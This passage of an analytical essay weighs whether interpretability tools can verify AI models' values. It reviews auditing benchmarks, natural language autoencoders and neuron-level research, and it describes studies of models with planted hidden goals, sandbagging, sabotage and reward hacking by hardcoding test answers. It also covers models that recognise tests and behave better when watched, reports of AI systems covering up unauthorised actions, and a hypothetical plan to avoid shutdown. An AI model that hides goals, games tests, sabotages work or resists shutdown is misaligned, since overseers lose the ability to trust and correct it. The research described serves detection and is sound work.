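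The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It examined each model 16 times with each tool and ended every run with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, in many varied versions | 58.0% |
| Prompts that make the model write the user's side of the chat, in many varied versions | 53.2% |
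| Opening words that the model's answer must start with, in many varied versions | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the text the model writes. A second AI writes many varied prompts for them, and without that AI they did no better than ordinary chat.

The internal tools included sparse autoencoders, steering, and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations). On the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. Steering towards honesty was especially unhelpful, because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have,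 which led the investigator to follow false leads.

Some tools did far better in individual cases than on average. One model had a hidden opposition to AI regulation, which the investigator found in only 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle, though two of the behavioural tools each found it in 15. In other cases the investigator failed to use good evidence. In one, a model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

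Some of the failures may therefore reflect a weak investigator, and others may reflect behaviours that were only weakly planted in the models. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models built on the smaller Qwen3-14B, and only 7 cleanly showed their stated behaviour. To pass, a model had to show the behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts designed to trigger it, and much more often than the original Qwen did. Missing a behaviour that a model seldom shows is a less serious failure. This criticism applies less to the Llama models, which all showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

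Internal tools ought to help most when a model's own account of itself is false. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 720 small models, each trained to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to explain it falsely, and some had no training in explanation. An AI investigator saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. When the explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were false or missing, tools that trace how strongly each input affects the decision raised accuracy by only 3 to 5 percentage points, and sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit.

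### Turning activations into sentences

In May 2026, Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's activations in ordinary sentences. Like a sparse autoencoder, the tool rewrites activations in a form from which it can rebuild them, but here the form is text. It works in four steps:

1. Researchers run a passage through the model they want to study and record its activations at one layer, for one word.
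2. A copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives those numbers in place of a word in its prompt and writes a short explanation of them.
3. A second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the explanation and tries to produce the original numbers.
4. Training rewards the verbalizer for explanations that lead to a close match, and adjusts the reconstructor so that its matches get closer.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score the match by the fraction of variance explained:

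score = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

A perfect match scores 1, and guessing the mean every time scores 0. If the average squared error were 0.5 for guessing the mean and 0.2 for the reconstructor, the score would be 0.6.

Starting the main training without preparation produced nonsense, so the two copies first train on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guesses what a model reading each passage would be thinking about. This gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4, which the main training raises to between 0.6 and 0.8. The reconstructor receives only the explanation, so the explanation has to carry information about the activations, but the training never directly rewards an explanation for being true.

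Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried the tool on the reward-pleasing model from March 2025. They trained the tool only on general text, not on the invented Oxford documents, although both halves of it began as copies of a model that had been trained on them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an AI investigator with the tool found the hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time without access to the model's training data. Without the tool, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

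This is at least a fourfold improvement, and it partly answers the worry that internal tools only help investigators search the training data. But the investigator still failed at least 85% of the time, even though the researchers had applied the tool to a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias. Someone looking for an unknown goal might not know which layer to choose. When the researchers trained the tool on a later layer, its explanations included some of the model's individual biases but never the motive that connected them.

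The tool has also helped find the cause of a fault that nobody planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The tool's explanations referred to that language long before the answer began, as if the user were really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language.

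Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, doubt that the tool was necessary here. They examined this case and three others published by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, and found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The tool may have led researchers to the right guess sooner, which is useful, but none of the four cases shows that it revealed anything an investigator would have missed without it.

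### Test awareness that a model doesn't mention

The tool's most useful result for judging a model's values is evidence that a model can suspect it is being tested without saying so. In one run of Anthropic's blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail anyone, and its written reasoning never mentioned that this might be a test. But an explanation of its activations read, "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

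To find out how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took explanations at 50 random points in each response and counted the model as aware if any of them referred to a test. By this measure, Opus 4.6 was aware in 16% of responses in a test of destructive actions during coding, though it never mentioned a test in writing. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and below 1% in ordinary use. It exceeded 5% in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing.

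Nobody can directly observe what a model believes, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed when the model's beliefs should have changed. It was higher in tests than in real use. It rose when they steered the model towards the idea of being tested and fell when they steered it away. Rewriting test prompts to be more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged. These results are good evidence that the tool detects awareness of tests.

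The 26% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often the model suspects a test. In the blackmail test, the measured rate was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test, because the 50 points sampled in each response mostly missed the passage where it did so. The method can also overestimate suspicion. If the tool wrongly mentioned a test at one point in 1,000, it would flag about 5% of responses in which the model suspected nothing.

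The finding suggests that an internal tool can be useful even when it identifies no goal, by showing which behavioural results deserve less trust. It doesn't show that Opus 4.6 would behave badly if it thought a situation was real.

### Errors in the explanations

Natural language autoencoders produce some false claims. One wrongly described a couplet about a man and a carrot as including the words "Wearing my white jacket". Researchers can catch this kind of error by reading the text, but they can't check claims about a model's plans this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more accurate than claims about details, and that claims repeated at several points in a text were more likely to be true. For the Opus 4.6 version, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports accuracies of 64% for claims about themes, 28% for named people or things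 and 24% for details.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* also reports an experiment on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in which one autoencoder was prepared with ordinary summaries and another with deliberately false ones. After the main training, the second rebuilt activations almost as well as the first, scoring 0.68 against 0.70, although a judge found 99.3% of its claims implausible. The ordinary version's share of plausible claims also fell during training, from 21% to 7.6%. The experiment used little training data, and the Opus version is clearly much more accurate, but the result shows that an autoencoder can rebuild activations well from explanations that are almost entirely wrong.

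*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) helps to explain why. The researchers took true explanations and falsified one claim in each. The altered explanations could still be used to identify the right activation from a set of 40 about 95% of the time, the same as the originals. Falsifying a claim increased the angular error of the rebuilt activation by 0.06 degrees, while substituting an explanation of a different activation increased it by nearly 24 degrees. Training therefore provides little incentive to correct a single false claim. This matters for values, because "the model wants to help the user" and "the model wants to appear to help the user" may differ by just one claim.

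Some of this looks fixable. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) changed the training so that an explanation has to distinguish between whole ranges of possible activations. This kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported details. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced false claims and improved results on auditing tasks, partly by letting the tool read several layers and positions at once. They also found that every test score improved early in training, but long training could make some auditing scores worse.

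### What a measured rate does to the odds

AuditBench's 58% is the best candidate for *d*, the detection rate in the formula for a passed check, because it comes from 56 models. The benchmark contains no models with acceptable values, so it can't be used to estimate *f*, the false alarm rate. The table therefore shows the result for two assumed values of *f*, with a prior of 10%. All three detection rates are for the most successful tool, which gives models raw text to continue. Sheshadri and colleagues' figures imply a detection rate of about 31% for models that learned from example conversations.

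| Models tested | *d* | Chance of acceptable values after a pass, if *f* = 0.1 | If *f* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from documents, weaker training against confessing | 87% | 43% | 29% |
| All 56 | 58% | 19% | 12% |
| Learned from example conversations | 31% | 13% | 7% |

With the overall detection rate and *f* = 0.1, passing the check raises the chance of acceptable values from 10% to 19%, but that second figure could range from 13% to 43% depending on how the models acquired their behaviour. Sampling error is also large because there are only 14 behaviours. If the tool nearly always finds some and almost never finds others, its true average detection rate for behaviours like these could be anywhere from about 32% to 84%. In the bottom right corner, passing lowers the chance of acceptable values, because the check flags acceptable models more often than bad ones.

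These figures are for a behavioural tool. Every internal tool in AuditBench scored below 51.6%, so with *f* = 0.1 a pass from any of them would raise the chance to no more than about 17%. None of this would change the mind of someone who thinks training rarely produces good values.

The 58% figure is probably too high for a real audit, because the investigator gets ten guesses and nobody in a real audit can say which of them is right. An investigator that always reports ten suspected goals would reject every model. To use it as a check, a developer would have to decide how much evidence justifies rejecting a model, and a stricter standard would lower *d*.

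Repeating an investigation raises the chance of finding a hidden goal, but also the chance of wrongly flagging an acceptable model. If an investigator finds a hidden goal in 15% of runs, and the runs are independent, 20 runs would find it at least once 96% of the time. But if each run also has a 5% chance of flagging an acceptable model, 20 runs would wrongly flag 64% of acceptable models at least once.

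Few auditing games include models that should pass the audit, so there is little evidence about how often audits raise false alarms in practice. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team at the UK AI Security Institute tried to identify which of five models were hiding their abilities. In the first phase, the team caught only one of the two that were and wrongly flagged the other three, which had harmless oddities that made them look suspicious. Probes of the models' activations did better than behavioural methods but also raised false alarms. Taylor and colleagues caution that five models are too few to estimate the rate of misses or false alarms.

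Auditing worked much better in a second game, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two benign ones. A researcher working with an automated auditor identified all five correctly within two hours. The auditor's summaries and scores exposed only one saboteur, because evidence against the others got lost among thousands of transcripts. The researcher caught the other two by reading the most suspicious transcripts. However, the saboteurs did not try to hide, and with only five models, the result is compatible at 95% confidence with a detection rate as low as 37% or a false alarm rate as high as 78%.

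### Whether planted goals resemble natural ones

In most auditing games, the investigator knows that the model has a hidden goal. A developer checking a new model wouldn't know whether it had one, and would have to decide when to stop looking. Planted goals may also be easier to detect than goals that arise in ordinary training, because researchers usually add them with brief training on one topic, which can leave obvious traces in the activations.

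Karvonen and colleagues tested tools on behaviour nobody had planted. Their automated system looks for odd responses to ordinary prompts, then edits the prompts to find the cause. For example, the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the system renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently caused it.

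The researchers then asked another AI to predict whether particular edits would change a model's behaviour. Access to sparse autoencoders, activation oracles or natural language autoencoders didn't improve its predictions, although all three had helped in games with planted goals. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted goal often shows up as a concept unrelated to the conversation. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something already in the prompt, and an investigator has to identify it as the cause. The natural language autoencoder's output almost always mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but it stated the connection between them in only 0.6% of cases.

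This is the best evidence so far that success with planted goals may not carry over. The evidence is limited, though, because the investigators could only read activations and weren't allowed to test causes by steering the model. A quirk such as misreading a function may also be a poor stand-in for a lasting goal. A model that wanted power might think about power in unrelated conversations, which would stand out much as a planted goal does.

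The way researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easy it is to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to plant three harmless quirks, including a preference for Italian food, in small models. They adjusted the training so that each quirk showed up about equally often under every method. Even so, some versions were far easier to find than others with tools that examine a model's internals. Mixing the quirk into the model's original training, which is closer to how a natural one would arise, often made it harder to find than adding it afterwards. Teaching the quirk to a new model from another model's answers usually made it much harder still.

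But planting a goal can also hide it by damaging the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 of the Pando models with a gentler method that did less harm to their general abilities. The models whose abilities recovered most also tended to become easier to read with the logit lens, an internal tool that translates a model's activations into the words it is likely to produce next. In a separate set of 19 models, those with better general knowledge were also easier to read (a correlation of 0.76). Realistic training may therefore make hidden goals harder to find in some ways and easier in others, and nobody knows which effect is larger for the most capable models.

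Those models are far larger than most in these experiments and have had much more training. Training pressure can make internal readings less reliable, so a tool that works on a lightly trained model may do worse on a finished product. But the investigators will improve too. AuditBench used a small model as its investigator, and much of the trouble came from that model's failure to follow up good evidence. A more capable model should do this better, but its training data may include descriptions of the games. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as their investigator because it had no knowledge of the March 2025 paper and so couldn't recall the answer.

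### Bad goals that look normal

Investigators found the reward-pleasing model's goal partly because an odd concept, bias in reward models, was active while it wrote recipes. A goal that comes from ordinary training may involve no odd concept. Suppose developers want a model to do what is good for its users, and it learns to seek users' approval instead. Concepts of users, approval and help would be active in nearly every conversation, just as they would be in a model with the intended goal. Even with a perfect list of the model's concepts, an investigator would find nothing out of place. CoinRun's agent is a simple example, since heading for the right-hand end of the level was part of playing the game well.

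The two goals would differ in how the concepts affect the model's choices. None of the auditing games so far measures how well tools detect such a difference, because each plants something the original model lacked. A detection rate from AuditBench could therefore be accurate for secret loyalties but far too high for goals that are only slightly wrong.

Developers could search for such differences automatically with Karvonen and colleagues' system, which costs $1 to $2 per investigation and needs no prior guess about what is wrong. They could run it on thousands of conversations to look for cases where a model chose approval over the user's interests, but a prompt can't give a model a real opportunity to take power.

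## Whether interpretability will improve fast enough, and how estimates respond when it does

Current tools miss so many planted goals that passing an audit gives little reason to rely on a model's values. A forecast that interpretability will provide verification in time therefore depends mostly on how quickly the tools will improve. Specialists have made confident judgements about this since at least 2023. Some were too hopeful, and others may have been too pessimistic.

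### What happened to sparse autoencoders

In October 2023, Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which made sparse autoencoders popular. It studied a tiny language model with one layer and 512 neurons. Cammarata recalls that a rater scored the neurons' interpretability from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A sparse autoencoder found features that were much easier to interpret. Anthropic said that, for the first time, the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models seemed to be "engineering rather than science".

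The next two years did not confirm this. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how the field received tens of millions of dollars, and how by 2024–2025 researchers were confused again. Methods that had worked on tiny models failed on real ones. Different teams that mapped the features of the same model got different maps, so a developer who wanted a complete list of the model's motives would not have known which map, if any, to trust. For practical jobs such as lie detection, simpler methods usually worked as well as the maps or better.

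Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders, hoping they would make any activation readable. Its researchers mostly measured how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild a model's activations from a given number of features. Their scores improved, but they couldn't tell from a score what the tool could do. A perfect score would have been very useful, but nobody knew how much a small improvement in an imperfect score helped.

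Google DeepMind's researchers learned more from practical tests. They had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable autoencoder features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders also did poorly at removing chosen knowledge from a model. Google DeepMind reported these results in 2025 and gave the method a lower priority. It still considers autoencoders powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for, such as a model's internal record of which people and places it has stored facts about. When researchers already know what they want to study, it recommends collecting examples and using simpler tools.

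Sparse autoencoders are therefore still useful for searching for unknown motives, which probes can't do. But although they sometimes find one, they can't show that none remain. The episode is also a reason to discount forecasts that extend a promising result from a small model to the largest ones, including forecasts from the people who know the method best.

### Why two laboratories changed direction

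On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks, saying that progress by its own researchers and others had been disappointing. The team now chooses problems that might matter for the safety of highly capable AI, and judges its progress by measurable tasks on current models, such as finding a deliberately planted goal. It wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and especially values work that would be useful within two to five, in case powerful AI arrives that soon.

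Its main example of the new approach came from Anthropic, whose existing alignment tests had unexpectedly shown a misalignment rate of 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for test awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

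The researchers repaired a broken behavioural test while understanding very little of what was happening inside the model. This is good evidence that partial understanding can raise a check's detection rate. Google DeepMind notes that in such experiments it is hard to tell whether a model misbehaves because it no longer suspects a test or because the steering has disrupted it in some other way.

The team also gave several reasons why full reverse-engineering still seemed far off:

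- Superposition makes concepts hard to separate, especially when a concept is spread over several layers.
- Sparse autoencoders rebuild activations with an error that shows no sign of going away.
- When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts often compensate, so the experiment doesn't cleanly show what the first part was doing.
- Models now reason at length, use tools and act over many turns, which gives researchers much more to explain.
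- Models designed to be easy to interpret show no sign of becoming cheap enough to compete with the most capable ones.

Google DeepMind claimed that one more researcher would probably achieve more by working on practical tasks than on the ambitious approach. But it didn't want everyone to abandon that approach, and it didn't rule out success with more time and investment.

Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic on 3 December 2026. The company's interpretability team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year it had moved towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models for misaligned thinking they don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team also does some basic research on how models think and generalise.

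Lindsey's reasons mainly concern how urgently Anthropic needs the practical work. Reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to catch problems, both with Claude Mythos 5.2 and with other models. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's. Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators often need to know what the model was thinking at the time to explain such an incident.

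Google DeepMind's announcement should affect a forecast more than Anthropic's, because it is direct evidence, from people who had tried full reverse-engineering, that the work was going badly. Anthropic's change would make sense even if the ambitious research were going well, because a company with serious incidents to investigate has good reason to deal with those first. Both changes take people away from the research most likely to show that nothing unknown drives a model's choices. Someone whose P(*I*) depends on a complete account of the network should therefore lower it somewhat, but someone who mainly expects interpretability to catch particular faults has reason to be more hopeful.

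### The 2027 target and outside forecasts

Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Published results in December 2026 fall well short. Every internal tool failed in about half or more of AuditBench's runs. An investigator using natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences, usually failed to find a planted motive without access to the training data.

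If "by 2027" means by the end of that year, Anthropic has about 13 months left. The 6 to 18 months that Lindsey mentions run from June 2027 to June 2028, so some of the team's current work may arrive too late. But the new priorities suit the target better than the old ones, because a developer can detect many problems without fully explaining the network.

Most AI researchers surveyed by the research group AI Impacts in 2023 doubted that even ordinary explanations of an AI's choices would be reliable five years later. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports that only 20% of respondents gave better than even odds that users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices.

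The survey answers are only a rough forecast of verification. Knowing why a system made one choice wouldn't show what it would do with a real chance to take power, so the survey question sets a lower standard in that respect. But the question is about ordinary users, and developers might learn to check a model's values with tools that users never see. The respondents also answered within weeks of *Towards Monosemanticity*, before the disappointment with sparse autoencoders and before the recent work on neurons.

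LessWrong displays a prediction market at 45% beside Google DeepMind's announcement. The market is about whether the post will rank among the site's top fifty for 2025, so it isn't a forecast about interpretability.

### A neuron for V shapes

On 15 October 2026, Cammarata published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls a working hypothesis. Many people reacted publicly to the same encouraging news, so their reactions provide a natural test of how much estimates of success depend on interpretability. Cammarata was criticising a view he had helped create. He had co-written the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous, and in 2023 he started the OpenAI project that found hardly any interpretable neurons in a language model.

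A neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. When Cammarata looked at the images again, he noticed that both contain a V shape. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. Cammarata said he spotted the pattern in about five seconds, after studying the model for thousands of hours. On 30 October he revised his essay to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

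In Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, gives an invented example of the same mistake. Suppose a neuron responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin. The list seems random until somebody realises that all five come from Italy.

A clever person can find something in common between almost any five objects, so an explanation like this has to predict new cases. The V-shape account does reasonably well at this. Hindustan Times reports that the neuron doesn't respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, so it isn't just detecting animals.

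Cammarata calls the general pattern recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron branches out from what it first detects to related things. One neuron started by detecting the letters "iy", then detected "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined unrelated things. Superposition would be a much worse problem, because the meanings of the concepts would give researchers no clue to how they were grouped.

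Cammarata's strongest evidence against superposition comes from retraining InceptionV1. When he and others first studied the network, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. He then made ordinary improvements to its design, without changing its size or training data, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, while the larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. If networks combine unrelated concepts in the same neuron when they run short of neurons, the smallest versions should have done so the most.

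His evidence on language models is more preliminary. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main function and about another 7% have two related functions. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

Cammarata acknowledges that the exact figures depend on what counts as one job. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines, so a researcher who includes weak activations will find more jobs. An earlier tool also assigned this neuron "unrelated jobs" because it looked only at the preceding text and missed that the neuron was predicting that the next word would be "boat". Cammarata advises treating the percentages as a rough guide.

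### Why 1.7% and 70% measure different things

Cammarata also returned to GPT-2 XL, an old OpenAI language model with 307,200 neurons. In his 2023 project, about 1.7% of them counted as interpretable. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have just one main meaning, Hindustan Times reports.

With a sample of 500, chance alone would move the 70% by only about four percentage points either way. The more serious problem is that the two figures measure different things. In 2023, an AI wrote an explanation of each neuron, and the researchers scored it by how well another AI could use it to predict the neuron's activations. A neuron with one clear meaning could fail because the explanation was poor. The new figure is Cammarata's estimate of how many neurons have one main meaning, made with much better AI tools and a different idea of what a single meaning can be.

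GPT-2 XL hasn't changed since 2023, so the increase must come from the methods and the standard, not from cleaner networks. Some of it is surely real progress in explaining neurons, but the published figures don't show how much. Researchers could find out by applying the 2023 scoring to new explanations of the same neurons. The comparison between 1.7% and the 90% for Qwen3-32B is even less direct, because those figures also come from different networks. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi, specifically warns readers not to take that comparison at face value.

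### The follow-up studies in November

On 10 November, Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, published a technical companion to the essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its specialised groups of neurons, called experts, for each piece of text. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts, the model's average prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role or one role that mattered far more than the others.

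They then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways:

1. A second AI used a description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time.
2. The researchers switched the neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that a replacement could have repaired.
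3. An AI used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion words and word fragments.

These tests answer much of the worry about convenient stories, because a bad description would fail them, but they are less demanding than they may sound. Suppose a neuron responds strongly to one passage in 1,000, and an AI uses the neuron's description to predict which passages those are. If the AI is wrong about 5% of the passages that trigger a strong response and 5% of those that don't, it would pick out about 51 passages in every 1,000, and only one of them would be right. A description that accurate can show what a neuron is mainly for, but it falls far short of predicting everything the neuron does.

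The average prediction error could also hide what matters most for safety. A motive that affected one conversation in a million would hardly change the average, so a developer couldn't assume that the weak activations contained nothing dangerous. Tigges and colleagues give an example of a rare role, describing a neuron that is about Colorado but occasionally has a role concerning tornadoes.

Anthropic published its own follow-up on 23 November. Shone and Dunlap examined three standard objections to studying neurons: that a neuron responds to unrelated inputs, that the way a model represents a concept changes from layer to layer, and that facts are spread across many neurons. Shone and Dunlap studied what a neuron adds to the model's output, whereas earlier work had mostly studied what makes it activate. They tested their conclusions by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other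 layers.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, activates both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for John, the Gospel writer. In both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John", which explains a mixture that would look arbitrary without seeing the output. An automated description of when the neuron activates didn't mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap's figure of about 1% or less for unrelated concepts largely resolves the first objection. To address the second, they moved a neuron's output across most layers and found that it kept roughly the same meaning. The third objection still partly holds, because they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. If values are stored like facts, researchers may be able to read the parts of a value without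 being able to switch it off in one place.

Another study found mixed results for larger models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the LessWrong user inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models to measure how many neurons each needs for a given word if its prediction error may rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needs about twenty times as many. A researcher explaining a single word would have twenty times as many neurons to consider and about 400 times as many pairs of neurons.

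### How people responded

Cammarata had long been pessimistic about understanding networks in detail, but he has changed his mind a great deal and now thinks the outlook "may be far better than I'd feared". His most hopeful claim is that studying neurons directly might be most of what interpretability needs, possibly in the near term. He labels this idea highly speculative and keeps it separate from his findings.

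Some of the strongest reactions came from people at OpenAI who don't work on interpretability. thezvi quotes Ball suggesting this might be "one of the most important single days in deep learning history". An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon thought it might be remembered as "a major moment in scientific history". He also thought the news was good enough that even Yudkowsky would have to lower his estimated chance of doom.

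Ball was more careful in his longer article for Hyperdimensional. He warned that Cammarata might well be wrong, or right about neurons but wrong about what they mean for the field. He was excited about what developers could do if interpretability were solved. They could turn down a model's tendencies to cheat and deceive, find out exactly why it had done something strange, and monitor its internals for deception while people used it. Many of the hardest problems in AI safety would then be solved or much closer to it.

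Specialists were less enthusiastic. Nanda found the work interesting, but IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* quotes him as calling it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning was too loose, and that several of the examples still looked like mixtures. Gao's reaction is known only second-hand, as thezvi quotes Evžen Wybitul as saying that interpretability researchers, including Gao, called the essay "fine". Gao also works at OpenAI, so company loyalty can't fully explain the split.

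Other researchers were harsher. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. His figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because someone could know the main function of most neurons and still understand very little of how they work together.

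Yudkowsky answered the essay with a parable instead of accepting its conclusions, according to IBTimes UK. Mowshowitz, writing in thezvi, interprets him as "slightly lowering his p(doom), but not all that much". Mowshowitz himself thinks the essay is important news about how these models form and makes some tasks look easier, but doesn't mean interpretability will soon be solved, let alone alignment.

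The specialists may have changed their estimates less partly because they had already seen some of the evidence. Arora and colleagues published their result on the sparsity of neurons in January 2026, and anyone who took it seriously should have found the October essay less surprising than someone who still believed neurons were hopeless.

None of these people gave their probability of success both before and after the essay, so their reactions give only a rough idea of how much each person's view changed. Posts written in the first excitement are also a poor record of what people think after reflection, as the difference between Ball's post and his article suggests.

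### What lies between readable neurons and verified values

People could agree completely about neurons and still respond very differently, because readable neurons are only useful for verification if researchers can get from them to an account of what the model values. Let *R* stand for the claim that most neurons are readable. If evidence changes only a person's belief in *R*, their forecast for interpretability changes as follows:

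change in P(*I*) = change in P(*R*) × [P(*I* given *R*) − P(*I* given not *R*)]

The table shows two invented readers of Cammarata's essay. It convinces both of them equally, raising their P(*R*) from 30% to 90%.

| Reader | P(*I*) if neurons are readable | P(*I*) if they aren't | P(*I*) before the essay | P(*I*) after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks readable neurons are most of the problem | 70% | 10% | 28% | 64% |
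| Thinks most of the work comes afterwards | 10% | 2% | 4% | 9% |

The first reader's forecast for interpretability rises by 36 percentage points and the second's by about 5. The effect on the chance of success also depends on how much verification would help. If the first reader shares the hypothetical optimist's view that verification would raise the chance of success from 30% to 70%, their overall estimate rises by about 14 points. If the second shares the pessimist's view that it would raise the chance from 0.1% to 20%, theirs rises by about one point, even though their forecast more than doubled.

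Nanda's example of the neurons for pointed objects and socks explains why someone might resemble the second reader. A harmful plan needn't involve any neuron that looks harmful. A model's plan to avoid being shut down might use neurons for the time of day, making backups, and spare storage on another computer. All of these would be active in ordinary office work, and each could have an accurate description. To find the plan, a researcher would have to work out what the neurons do together on a particular occasion.

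Cammarata expects networks to get easier to understand as researchers explain more of them. He compares a network to a crossword, in which each answer limits what the neighbouring ones can be. So he thinks understanding the whole network may be easier than isolating one vague concept such as deception, which probably consists of many smaller parts that researchers will discover only by looking. AI agents could also run the experiments on an enormous scale. He and Nanda disagree about what happens after researchers have described the neurons. If each description makes the next part easier to explain, the number of possible combinations matters much less. But if important behaviour depends on combinations that the descriptions don't predict, researchers could describe nearly every neuron and still miss it.

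The obstacles that Nanda and his Google DeepMind colleagues listed in 2025 also help to explain his small update. If Cammarata is right, superposition is much less of a problem, and researchers who study neurons directly avoid the error that comes from rebuilding activations with a second network. But Cammarata's essay does less to remove two other difficulties. Parts of a network would still compensate for each other in experiments, and models would still act over long tasks with many steps.

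It is also unclear whether results on ordinary text apply to unusual situations. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the LessWrong user testingthewaters (2026) compares the Goodfire results with the aims that interpretability researchers set out in 2021. Those researchers wanted to explain unexpected harmful behaviour, and perhaps to anticipate it in models not yet built. An accurate description of what a neuron does in typical passages is a useful start, but the behaviour that matters most may occur in circumstances unlike any in the text that researchers used.

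Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that developers who could see bad values in a model might still not know how to give it good ones. For someone who believes this, even a large improvement in interpretability should have only a small effect on their estimate of success. Roon's hope that alignment could become a "normal science", by contrast, assumes that researchers will learn to control what training does to a model's values once they can see it.

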